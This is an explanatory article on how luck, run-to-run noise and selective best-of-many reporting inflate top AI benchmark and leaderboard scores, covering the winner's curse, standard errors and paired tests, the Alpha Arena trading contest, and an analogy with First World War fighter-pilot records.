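# Skill and luck in top AI evaluation scores: how to judge a record when only the best of many results is shown

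## How a top score can come from skill, luck or selection

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers, and a leaderboard ranks AI models by the share of tasks they solve. SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used benchmarks, has 500 reported software problems, and a model solves one when its fix passes the automated tests. Companies use such rankings to choose products and researchers use them to claim state-of-the-art results, often based on small differences in score. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) counted 13 rises in the top score on SWE-bench Verified during 2025, with a median rise of 0.8 percentage points.

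A model can get the top score because it is better than the others, because the tasks happened to suit it, because its one run went well, or because its developer produced many results and published the best. Usually more than one of these reasons applies, and you can't tell them apart from the published score alone.

### Three ways of being the best of many

Every record is the highest of some collection of results. The collections differ in what they contain and in who gets to see them.

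On an open leaderboard, the top score is selected from all the competitors' entries, and anyone can see them. Xu and colleagues used a snapshot of SWE-bench Verified with 173 entries and a record of which tasks each entry solved. With such data, an outsider can estimate how much of the top score is likely due to luck.

The results can also all come from one model. A run is one complete pass through a benchmark, and two runs of the same model rarely get the same score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents on SWE-bench Verified ten times each. One of them averaged 31.4%, with scores ranging from 28.8% to 32.4%. Publishing only the 32.4% would be best-of-N reporting, with N equal to ten. An attempt is one try at one task, and choosing the best attempts raises the score far more than choosing the best run, because the choice is made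 separately for each task. With different supporting software, the same model solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 52.9% at least once in five. The higher figure is legitimate if it is reported as pass@5, which measures what the model can do with five tries and a reliable way to identify a successful one.

Near the end of a project, a developer usually has several variants of a model that it could release, such as different fine-tunes (versions given further training) of one base model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which the public votes between two anonymous answers, let a few companies test many variants in private and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Yang and Chen (2026) call this hidden selection in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*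 Only the developer knows what the losing variants were, how many there were and how similar they were to one another. Some variants really are better than others, which isn't true of reruns, and this helps the developer's case. Picking the top one of 27 yields a luckier score and probably a somewhat better model, and outsiders can't tell the two gains apart.

### True score and noise

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from an endless, unseen pool of similar questions. A model's true score is the average it would get over endless new questions and runs of the same kind. Skill here means only the true score, not intelligence or usefulness at work. Luck, or noise, is the difference between the observed score and the true one. A model with a true score of 70% that solves 73% of a benchmark has had three percentage points of good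 luck.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes two sources of noise. The first is the sample of tasks. Suppose models A and B each answer a given question the same way every time, and on 100 true-or-false questions A gets 50 right and B gets 52. Another 100 questions of the same kind could easily reverse the order, because the number right typically varies by about five from one sample to the next. The second is variation between runs, since a language model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next. In an example of Miller's, where the model's chance of solving a task is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, the sample of tasks accounts for a third of the variance of a one-run score and variation between runs for two thirds. Averaging repeated runs on the same tasks can remove at most that two thirds.

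*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's true score more narrowly, as the success rate the model would approach over endless trials on the benchmark's own questions. That is the right target for someone who cares about those questions in particular. A claim that a model is good at mathematics or programming also covers questions outside the benchmark, so it needs the wider definition.

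The standard error is the typical size of the noise. For a model that solves a share p of n independent tasks, with one attempt at each, the formula is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the score of a model that solves half of them has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 164), or 3.9 percentage points. With 500 tasks and a 70% success rate, the standard error is 2.05 points. About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true score, so even on a 500-task benchmark, a score three or four points too high or too low is not unusual. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

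### Why the highest of several noisy scores is too high

Even if each score on a leaderboard is unbiased, meaning that its errors would cancel over many repetitions, the top score will be too high on average. This effect is called the winner's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that it occurs in any decision that picks the option with the highest estimated value.

Even when nobody cheats, the winner's observed score is, on average, at least as high as its true score. The proof compares the winner, which has the highest observed score, with the best entrant, which has the highest true score. The winner's observed score is at least as high as the best entrant's observed score, which equals the best entrant's true score on average. That true score is in turn at least as high as the winner's true score. The winner's observed and true scores are equal on average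 only when the best entrant comes first every time.

The older name for this effect, the winner's curse, comes from auctions. In the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million, according to *Decision System Engineering* (2026). The oil under a tract is worth roughly the same to every bidder, so the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated it most. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the winning bid averaged $10.01.

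How large the excess is depends on how many entrants there are. Take N entrants with the same true score, give each of them independent noise with the usual bell-shaped (normal) distribution, and measure in standard errors. The expected value of the highest is

E(N) = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

where φ is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ the share of it below x. One entrant lands at x, the other N − 1 land below it, and any of the N could be the one on top. The integral has no simple solution for general N, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* has a lookup table of exact values, from which these come:

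| Number of entrants, N | Expected maximum, in standard errors | In points, when the standard error is 2.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.1 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.1 |

For other values of N, half the approximate range given in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) is close enough. That half-range is the point below which a share (N − 0.375)/(N + 0.25) of the bell curve lies. The first few entrants raise the excess most, and going from 5 to 50 entrants does not quite double it.

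Suppose twenty models all have a true score of 70%, and each takes its own independent test of 500 tasks. The standard error is 2.05 points. The winner should score about 70 + 1.87 × 2.05 = 73.8%, and by symmetry the model in last place should score about 66.2%. The scores would typically spread over nearly eight points, so the table of results would seem to rank the models by skill even though they are equally good. The winner's own error bar gives little protection against this mistake. Any one model has a 2.5% chance of scoring above 74.0% (1.96 standard errors above its true score), but the chance that at least one of the twenty does so is about 40%.

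When some entrants' scores are noisier than others', the noisiest entrants are overrepresented at the top. *Decision System Engineering* notes that six of the 50 top-scoring schools in Pennsylvania came from the smallest 3%, four times what their share of schools would predict. A small school's average varies widely because it depends on few pupils, so small schools are overrepresented at the bottom of such lists too. The same happens on a leaderboard that ranks models with few votes alongside models with many.

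The twenty models above took separate tests, but on most real leaderboards the models share one set of tasks, so their errors are correlated. An easy set of tasks raises every score, and Wang observes that similar models tend to do similarly on each question. Yang and Chen split the noise in each score into a shared part and an independent part. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the independent part has a standard error √(1 − ρ) times the full one. The shared part raises or lowers all the scores on a benchmark together, so only the independent part decides who wins, and the winner's expected excess shrinks by the same factor. At a correlation of 0.5, the excess falls from 3.8 points to 2.7, and at 0.9 it falls to 1.2. Xu and colleagues simulated a leaderboard modeled on SWE-bench Verified, with shared task difficulty and models of unequal skill, and found that the winner's score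 exceeded its true score by 1.41 points on average.

### From a score back to a skill

Inferring a model's skill from its score requires reasoning backwards from the result to what produced it. This reasoning uses the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under a given hypothesis about skill. A model with a true score of 80% would solve exactly 8 of 10 tasks about 30% of the time, compared with about 4% for a model with a true score of 50%. A result of 8 out of 10 is therefore roughly seven times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second.

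Getting from that ratio to the probability that the true score is 80% also requires a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible skill was before the data came in. Combining the prior with the likelihood gives the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each skill is afterwards. *LLM-Prior* (2025) works through the same numbers with a coin that lands heads 8 times in 10. A common choice of prior is the Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two settings. Updating it means adding the number of successes to the first setting and the number of failures to the second. With a flat prior, Beta(1, 1), the posterior is Beta(9, 3), which peaks at the raw success rate of 0.8. Someone fairly confident that the coin is fair might start from Beta(5, 5), which gives a posterior of Beta(13, 7) with a peak at 0.67.

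For a leaderboard, the natural prior is the distribution of true skill across the whole field. If we knew that all twenty models in the example had a true score of 70%, our estimate for the winner would stay at 70%, whatever it had just scored. If skill varied widely and scores had little noise, the adjusted estimate would keep most of the winner's lead. Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of adjustment, which they call "disciplined skepticism", as the remedy for the curse. The prior is hard to find because nobody observes true skill directly.

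### Four questions about a record

People who argue over a top score are often arguing about different things. At least four questions hide in "is it really that good?":

1. Is the top score inflated, and by how much?
2. Is the leader truly the best of the field?
3. How unusual is the leader's skill among its peers?
4. Would the result repeat?

All four take the tasks as given. Whether the tasks measure the ability the benchmark is named for is a separate question, as Xu and colleagues point out, and correcting for luck doesn't answer it.

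Inflation and being the best come apart easily. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for both in the case of three options whose true values lie at equal distances:

| Gap between neighbors, in standard errors | Average excess of the winner's score, in standard errors | Chance that the winner is truly the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
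| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

With a gap of one standard error, the winner is the right pick nearly three times in four, but its score is still more than half a standard error too high. By contrast, if twenty near-copies of one model had scores that correlated at 0.99, the winner's score would be less than 0.4 points too high on the 500-task test, but the order among them would still be close to random.

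A leader can also be the best in its field but only slightly better than the rest. Someone of fairly ordinary skill can even have a spectacular record. In *Theory of aces*, Simkin and Roychowdhury estimate that Manfred von Richthofen, who had more victories than any other German fighter pilot of the First World War, was most likely only in the top 27% of his peers by skill.

A model that came first partly by luck should score lower when it is retested on fresh tasks, on average at its true score. Rerunning it on the old tasks removes the luck of the run, but the luck in which tasks were chosen remains, so a score can stay high over any number of reruns and then drop on new questions. On a single task, scores can vary greatly from run to run. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on business software, two models shared a best score of 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task, and one of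 them, Qwen, scored 0.10 on another run.

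## Measuring how far scores move by luck alone

A gap between two models' scores means little unless we know how large a gap luck alone would produce. Rerunning the models on the same tasks measures part of that luck, but the part that comes from the choice of tasks has to be calculated.

### Where the noise comes from

Results vary between runs partly because a model picks each word with some randomness. An agent, meaning a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser, also depends on things outside the model. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists slow or unstable web services, the evaluation software's rules for retries and time limits, and the grading. In the paper's tests, an attempt that took more than 120 seconds counted as wrong, so a slow server could make a model fail a question. The grader is often another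 language model, called a "judge", which may pass an answer once and fail the same answer the next time.

For n tasks and T runs, the variance of a model's average score (the square of its standard error) is

Var = σ_b² / n + σ_w² / (nT)

where σ_b² is the variance in the model's success rate from task to task, and σ_w² is the variance between attempts at the same task. Raising T shrinks only the second term.

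Mustahsan and colleagues ran several models 64 times on 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents. GPT-5 with web search averaged 77.3%. The paper's variances imply a standard error of about 6.0 points for a single run and 4.2 points for the average of all 64, so even after 3,200 answers the 95% interval ran from 68.9% to 85.8%. The paper also gives a simpler formula that treats every answer as independent, which would put GPT-5's standard error at 0.7 points. That is six times too small for estimating accuracy on new questions.

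For a fixed number of runs, adding new tasks lowers the standard error more than repeating the same ones. If success rates vary five times as much between tasks as results do between runs of the same task, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each.

Many reruns can still show which model is better on a particular set of questions. On the 50 FRAMES questions, Claude 4.5 Haiku averaged 68.4% and the larger Claude 4.5 Sonnet 66.4%. After 64 runs, the run-to-run noise in each average is only about half a point, so Haiku was very probably better on those 50 questions. It is much less certain that Haiku would also be better on another 50.

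### Why gaps on shared tasks are less noisy

When models are tested on the same tasks, luck in which tasks were chosen moves all their scores together, so the gap between two models' scores is less noisy than you would expect from their separate error bars.

Suppose model A solves 350 of 500 tasks and model B solves 365, a gap of three points. If they had taken separate sets of tasks, the gap would have a standard error of 2.9 points, and it would be no evidence that B is better. On a shared set, the tasks that both solved or both failed say nothing about which is better, and everything depends on the tasks where they disagree. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which uses only those:

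χ² = (|a − b| − 1)² / (a + b)

Here a is the number of tasks that only A solved, and b is the number that only B solved. If the models were equally good, χ² would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time.

If A and B disagree on 45 tasks, and B wins 30 and A wins 15, χ² is 4.36 and the standard error of the gap is 1.3 points. That is fairly good evidence for B. If they disagree on 105 tasks, and B wins 60 and A wins 45, χ² is only 1.87 and the standard error is 2.0 points. The published scores are 70% and 73% in both cases, so outsiders can run this test only when the leaderboard releases results for each task.

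One run per model is enough for the test, because the randomness of a run shows up as extra disagreements. The test assumes that the tasks are independent, which would be false if a server outage spoiled a large part of one run.

### Ten runs of the same coding agent

Bjarnason and colleagues made the largest measurement of run-to-run noise on a coding benchmark, in the SWE-bench Verified reruns mentioned earlier. They tested three models: Qwen3-32B, a version of Qwen3-32B called DeepSWE-preview that was trained further for coding, and the much larger Devstral-2. They ran each model in two scaffolds (the software that gives the model its task and carries out its commands) and at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next word. One setting was the temperature recommended by the model's developer, and the other was zero, at which the model should always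 pick the most likely word. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

The table gives the average score over ten runs, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
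| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. That gap depends on the number of runs (ten draws from a bell curve typically span about three standard deviations), so the standard deviation is more useful for judging a claim. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single runs of the same agent would differ by two points or more about a third of the time, and by three or more about one time in six. Many papers announce improvements of this size after one run each of the old and new systems.

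Some differences in the table are far too large to be due to luck. Devstral-2 scored 29 points higher in one scaffold than in the other, so when leaderboard entries use different scaffolds, their scores reflect the scaffold as well as the model.

Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the standard deviation, which stayed the same or rose in all six comparisons, although ten runs are too few to show a real increase. For DeepSWE-preview, it also lowered scores by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other. Some randomness remains at temperature zero because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which other requests they are processing at the same time. A tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied words the model picks, and every later word depends on the ones before it.

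Qwen3-32B tried twice at temperature zero to add a method to a class in Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the two attempts were identical. Then one attempt planned to search for the class, and the other planned to check the source code. The first searched a single file and put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task. Attempts usually diverge sooner. For DeepSWE-preview in the nano-agent scaffold, the median split came at the 5th token at the recommended temperature and at the 56th at temperature zero.

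All ten runs used the same 500 tasks, so these standard deviations don't include luck in which tasks were chosen. The standard-error formula from the previous section does include it. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the formula gives a total standard error of 2.1 points, while the run-to-run standard deviation is 1.5, so variation between runs accounts for about half of the variance. For Qwen3-32B in nano-agent, it accounts for less than a fifth. Very high scores have less room to vary. If a model solves 90% of 500 tasks, its run-to-run standard deviation is at most about 1.3 points.

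Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, when the standard deviation between runs is σ, each agent needs

n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

runs. With σ at 1.5 points, that means 9 runs per agent for a two-point difference and 36 for a one-point difference. For 0.8 points, the median rise in the benchmark's top score during 2025, it means about 55. Even then, the answer holds only for these 500 tasks.

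### Benchmarks where reruns agreed better

Other benchmarks look steadier. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 258 scenarios that require reading images and acting on them through software tools. It repeated the whole test three times for two models. The standard deviation was 1.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Kimi 2.6, and the rankings didn't change.

This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems. A standard deviation from three runs is very rough, and the 95% interval around GPT-5.4's figure goes from 0.6 to 7.6 points. The ranks were also unlikely to change, because both models had scored 41.5% in the main results and the nearest other models were five points below and nearly seven above. Ma and colleagues didn't rerun the top two models, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 48.8% and 48.1%, a difference of two scenarios.

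They isolated the judge's noise by having it grade the same recorded attempts three times. The standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79 points, about as large as those of the full reruns. A good part of the run-to-run noise may therefore come from the grading, at least on this benchmark.

Using a different judge model moved the scores much further, by up to 12 points, though the order of the ten agents stayed nearly the same. This is bias rather than noise, because rerunning the evaluation would not average it out. A bias that raises every score by a similar amount has little effect on the ranking. But the Qwen judge scored Qwen agents 6.8 points higher than a Gemini judge did, and other agents 1.3 points higher, and a bias like that could change which agent ranks first.

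Mustahsan and colleagues found that consistency depends on both the questions and the model. They measured it with the intraclass correlation, σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²), which is the share of the variance in single answers that comes from differences between questions. A value near 1 means a model gets the same questions right every time. On GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use with three levels of difficulty, GPT-5's correlation was 0.77 on the easiest level. GPT-4o's was 0.30 on the hardest, where it solved 6.6% of the questions. About 70% of the variance in that case came from differences between attempts at the same question.

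A gain in accuracy can be real even when the intraclass correlation falls, so the paper's recommendation to trust a gain only if both rise is too strict. On the FRAMES questions, GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by 14 points when both could search the web, while the intraclass correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.50. After 64 runs each, run-to-run noise can't explain a gap that large. GPT-5 was better on those questions but less consistent, which matters to someone who needs the same answer every time.

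### Subtracting the noise from the spread

Once the noise has a number, it is possible to estimate how much the models on a leaderboard differ in skill. Their scores spread out partly because their true scores differ and partly because noise pushes them further apart. If the noise is unrelated to skill, the two variances add up, so

variance of true scores = variance of observed scores − variance of the noise

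Suppose twenty models each take their own test of 500 tasks. Their scores average about 70% and have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The noise has a standard error of 2.05 points. Squaring both gives 6.25 − 4.20 = 2.05, and the square root of that is 1.4. The true scores have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and only a third of the variance in the table of results is skill. (Subtracting the standard deviations without squaring them would give 0.45, which is wrong.)

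With only twenty models, this estimate is imprecise. Twenty equally good models would produce a spread of 2.5 points or more about 8% of the time, and the 95% interval for the true spread runs from zero to about three points. If the subtraction gives a negative number, noise alone can explain the observed spread, and the best estimate of the true spread is zero.

Subtracting the full standard error is correct in this example only because each model had its own tasks. When models share tasks, only the independent part of the noise widens the spread. This part consists of each model's luck with its own runs and its luck in getting tasks that suit it better than they suit the others. We can estimate its size from the disagreements between models. For each pair, we square the standard error of the gap between their scores on the shared tasks, then halve the result because the gap contains the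 luck of both models. We then average over all pairs. For the two models that disagreed on 105 tasks, the halved value is 2.1, about half of the full noise variance.

Someone who cares only about the tasks in the benchmark should subtract just the run-to-run variance, which is even less. The table shows the effect of each choice on the same observed spread of 2.5 points, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.2 points.

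| Tasks and question | Noise variance to subtract | True spread, in points | Share of variance that is skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks; skill on fresh tasks | 4.20 | 1.4 | 33% |
| Shared tasks; skill on fresh tasks | 2.10 | 2.0 | 66% |
| Shared tasks; skill on these tasks only | 1.44 | 2.2 | 77% |

Subtracting 4.20 on a shared benchmark would make the models look more alike than they are. But if we subtracted only the run-to-run variance and then made a claim about programming in general, we would be counting a lucky match between model and tasks as skill.

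### A contest with one run per model

None of these methods works when each model has a single result that nobody can break down into independent tasks. Alpha Arena, a trading contest run by the AI company Nof1, was such a case. Starting on October 18, 2025, six models each traded $10,000 of real money for 17 days. They traded contracts that let them bet on the rise or fall of six cryptocurrencies, with borrowed money if they chose. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* explains that all six had the same instructions and the same market data, with no news. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* gives the final results:

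| Model | Profit or loss on $10,000 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +$2,232 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +$489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −$3,081 |
| Grok 4 | −$4,531 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −$5,671 |
| GPT-5 | −$6,267 |

The gaps are huge by the standards of a benchmark, but Nof1 ran only one account per model over one period, so there is no measure of luck to compare them with. Several accounts per model over the same days would have shown how much profit varies from run to run, and contests in many separate periods would have shown how much it depends on the market. The models made a decision every two or three minutes, but thousands of decisions in one stretch of the market are very different from thousands of independent tasks. Claude, for example, almost never bet on a fall in prices, a habit that makes or loses money depending on whether the market rises or falls.

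The models' results depended heavily on when the contest ended. On October 27, Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money, but about a week later they had lost most of the gain. Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, simulated a trader who bought and sold the same coins at random, with similar borrowing and a similar number of trades. About 10% of the simulated traders did as well as the best model had done by October 27. With six independent random traders, the chance that at least one would do so is about 47%. Ross found no sign in the final results that any model traded better than at random.

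Nof1 warned from the start that "early successes may be the result of luck". In its post, it also acknowledged the small samples and short period, and said it wasn't trying to name a permanent best trader from a single run. Nof1 was more interested in habits, such as how often a model trades or bets on falling prices, and it saw consistent differences in these between models in several trial runs before the launch. Those differences may well be real even if the ranking by profit is luck.

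A follow-up later in 2025 had eight models trade US technology stocks for two weeks in four versions of the contest. According to ThinkAdvisor (2026), only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of the money. Grok 4.20 had the best result, in the version where the models could see how their rivals were doing. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) reports that gain as 34.6%, but Grok returned only 12.1% over all four versions, so its other three accounts averaged less than 5%. The four versions aren't true repeats, because each had different instructions, and all covered the same two weeks.

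ThinkAdvisor also reports a count by the blog Flat Circle of 11 AI trading contests. At least one model made money in every contest, but the median model made money in only two. With several volatile accounts in each contest, luck alone would often leave at least one with a profit.

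## Estimating the spread of skill from victory counts

According to an old story that may not be true, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked General Leslie Groves, the military head of the atomic bomb project, how many generals were great. Groves said about three in every hundred, and that any general who had won five major battles in a row could safely be called great. Fermi replied that when the opposing forces are about equal, a general has one chance in two of winning a battle and one in 32 of winning five in a row. That is about three in a hundred, so luck alone would produce about as many great generals as Groves had counted. Hunter, in *Is the Result Due to Mathematical Probability or Individual Merit?*, quotes the story from a book by the management writer W. Edwards Deming.

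Fermi's calculation shows that luck could explain the number of great generals, but generals of unequal ability could produce nearly the same number. Suppose half of them win 40% of their battles and half win 60%. Then 4.4% would win five in a row, compared with 3.1% if all won 50%, and we would need the records of about 700 generals to tell those figures apart. It would help more to know how many lost their first battle, how many of the rest lost their second, and so on, because differences in skill show up clearly in those counts.

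Simkin and Roychowdhury had records of this kind for the 2,894 German fighter pilots of the First World War, who had 6,759 credited victories and 810 defeats in total.

### Testing equal skill

A recorded fight here means one that ended in a credited victory or a defeat, which makes 7,569 recorded fights. Suppose every pilot had the same defeat rate r, the chance of losing any one of them. The likelihood of the whole record is then

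L(r) = r^810 × (1 − r)^6759

and it is highest when r equals the share of fights lost, 810/7,569, or about 0.107.

The victories were very unevenly distributed. In an earlier paper on the fame of the aces (pilots with at least five victories), Simkin and Roychowdhury counted 392 German aces with a total of 5,050 victories. So about 14% of the pilots had about three quarters of the victories. Manfred von Richthofen had 80.

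This looks like strong evidence of skill, but equally good pilots would also end up with very different scores. A pilot with a defeat rate of 0.107 wins 80 fights before losing one with probability (1 − 0.107)^80, or 1.17 in 10,000. Among 2,894 such pilots, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 0.000117)^2894 ≈ 0.29

An event with a probability of 0.29 is no great surprise, so Richthofen's record alone doesn't rule out equal skill.

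The calculation overstates the scores that luck alone could produce, because it lets every pilot fight until defeated. If a defeat ends a pilot's record, as the model assumes, then 2,084 of the 2,894 pilots never lost a recorded fight. Their records ended for other reasons, such as the end of the war, and many of them had little chance to build up a high score.

### Where equal skill fails

The assumption of equal skill leads to a much stronger prediction about the order of the defeats. If every pilot had the same defeat rate, it would be about 10.7% in every fight. In the German records, it was about 24.7% in the first fight and 7.1% in the fifth, and it later leveled off near 3%.

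Luck can't explain this pattern. In fights 11 to 30, pilots lost 51 times out of 1,619, or about 3.2%. If all pilots were equally skilled, we would expect 173 defeats, with a standard deviation of 12. The actual count is about ten standard deviations lower.

The aces' victory counts support the same conclusion. In the earlier paper's data, the number of aces fell by about 8% with each additional victory. If all pilots had been equally skilled, defeats alone would have removed 10.7% of the remaining pilots between one victory and the next, and the end of the war would have removed more. The pilots who had already won several fights must therefore have lost less often than the average pilot.

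### How unequal skill lowers the defeat rate

The defeat rate can fall in this way even if no pilot improves. Imagine 1,000 pilots, of whom 520 have a 45% chance of losing each fight and 480 have a 3% chance. In the first fight, 234 of the weaker pilots and 14 of the better ones lose, for a defeat rate of 24.8%. By the fifth fight, only about 48 weaker pilots are left, along with 425 better ones, and the defeat rate is 7.2%. By the eleventh, almost all the weaker pilots are gone and the rate is 3.2%.

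The general model replaces the two groups with a skill distribution p(r), which describes how common each defeat rate is among the pilots. A pilot with defeat rate r survives n fights with probability (1 − r)^n. For a pilot picked at random, we average over the distribution:

P(n) = ∫ (1 − r)^n p(r) dr

The chance of surviving n fights and then losing the next one is P(n) − P(n+1). Dividing by P(n) gives the defeat rate among the pilots still fighting:

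defeat rate in fight n + 1 = [P(n) − P(n+1)] / P(n) = ∫ r (1 − r)^n p(r) dr / ∫ (1 − r)^n p(r) dr

This is an average of the defeat rate r, with each pilot weighted by (1 − r)^n. Each further fight multiplies a pilot's weight by 1 − r, which is 0.97 for a pilot who loses 3% of the time and 0.55 for one who loses 45% of the time. The average therefore falls with each fight, unless all the pilots have the same defeat rate.

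The same effect appears wherever individuals leave a group at different rates. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's ruses*, warned that the people, animals or machines at highest risk tend to die or fail first as a group ages, so the group's death rate can follow a very different path from the risk of any individual in it. Fader and Hardie (2007), in *How to Project Customer Retention*, used the effect to explain why a company's long-standing customers cancel less often than its new ones. The customers most likely to cancel may have left already, although the usual explanation is that customers grow more loyal.

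### Sorting or learning

Pilots may also have learned from experience, which would look the same as sorting in these records. Suppose all the pilots were identical and improved on the same schedule, with a 24.7% risk in their first fight, 7.1% in their fifth, and so on. This would fit the defeat rates perfectly, because each pilot loses at most once and nobody can compare a pilot's early risk with the same pilot's later risk. The model with unequal skill assumes that each pilot's r is fixed. If pilots improved, part of the spread it estimates is the difference between beginners and veterans.

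Individual risk can even rise while the group's risk falls. *"How to Project Customer Retention" Revisited* (Fader, Hardie and colleagues, 2018) extended the subscription model to let each customer's chance of canceling change over time. When that chance changed, it was more likely to rise than fall, even though the group's cancellation rate was falling.

Direct evidence from a later war indicates that a pilot's risk isn't fixed. In *Killer Incentives*, Ager, Bursztyn and colleagues (2022) studied more than 5,000 German fighter pilots of the Second World War. After a pilot received a public honor, his former peers scored more victories but also died more often. An earlier version by Ager, Bursztyn and Voth (2016) found that the effect depended on ability. The best pilots won more fights without dying more often, while average pilots won only a few more and died at a significantly higher rate.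 The defeat rate thus reflects a pilot's appetite for risk as well as ability.

### What the undefeated pilots add

To estimate p(r) from the records, we need the likelihood of each pilot's record. A pilot who won v fights and then lost contributes P(v) − P(v+1). For a pilot who won v fights and never lost, we know only that the pilot survived v fights, which has probability P(v). The likelihood of all the records is the product of these terms:

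L = ∏ [P(v) − P(v+1)] over defeated pilots × ∏ P(v) over undefeated pilots

A pilot with no victories and no defeat contributes P(0), which is 1, and so has no effect on the estimate.

A given number of victories is stronger evidence of a low defeat rate if the pilot was never defeated. For an undefeated pilot with ten victories, the likelihood is 0.97^10 = 0.74 at a defeat rate of 3% per fight and 0.75^10 = 0.056 at 25%, so the record is 13 times as likely under the lower rate. If the pilot lost the eleventh fight, we multiply these likelihoods by 0.03 and 0.25, and the record is only 1.6 times as likely under the lower rate.

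Leaving out the undefeated pilots would therefore make the whole population look much worse than it was. The omission would matter most among pilots with the most victories. The number of aces fell by about 8% with each additional victory, but defeats removed only about 3% of experienced pilots per fight, so more than half of these pilots' records must have ended without a defeat.

The formula assumes that undefeated pilots stopped fighting for reasons unrelated to their skill. Pilots who stopped because the war ended fit that assumption well. But if commanders tended to move their best pilots to safer jobs, fewer of them would appear in the later fights, and the records of the remaining pilots would understate how good the best pilots were.

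### Fitting a beta distribution

The likelihood can score any proposed distribution, but it doesn't supply one to start from. A common choice is the beta distribution, with its two settings a and b. Since r is a chance of losing, defeats add to a and victories add to b. Pilots who have won their first n − 1 fights therefore have defeat rates distributed as Beta(a, b + n − 1), and the average of that distribution is the defeat rate in fight n:

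defeat rate in fight n = a / (a + b + n − 1)

Fader and colleagues trace this model to a 1962 paper by Pielou on plant populations. Potter and Parker used it in 1964 to model the number of menstrual cycles before a woman conceives.

Two recorded rates are enough to fix the two settings. For the pilots, the first and fifth fights give

a / (a + b) = 0.247 and a / (a + b + 4) = 0.071

The solution is a = 0.399 and b = 1.215. The table compares this curve with the records, with equal skill, and with the two groups of pilots imagined above.

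| Fight | Recorded | Equal skill | Beta | Two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.7% | 10.7% | 24.7% | 24.8% |
| 5 | 7.1% | 10.7% | 7.1% | 7.2% |
| 11 to 30 | 3.2% | 10.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| 50 | too few fights | 10.7% | 0.8% | 3.0% |

The averages for fights 11 to 30 depend on how many pilots reached each fight. The table uses the 8% decline per victory among the aces to estimate those numbers. With these estimates, the beta curve predicts 38 defeats in 1,619 fights, compared with the 51 recorded. If the curve were right, luck would produce 51 or more defeats about one time in 40.

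That would be fairly good evidence against the curve if its settings were exact, but they come from noisy rates. The 392 aces are the pilots who won a fifth fight, so about 420 must have fought one and about 30 lost it. With so few defeats, the 7.1% defeat rate has a standard error of about 1.2 points. If the true rate was 8.3%, the beta curve would predict about 46 defeats in fights 11 to 30, and 51 defeats would not be surprising.

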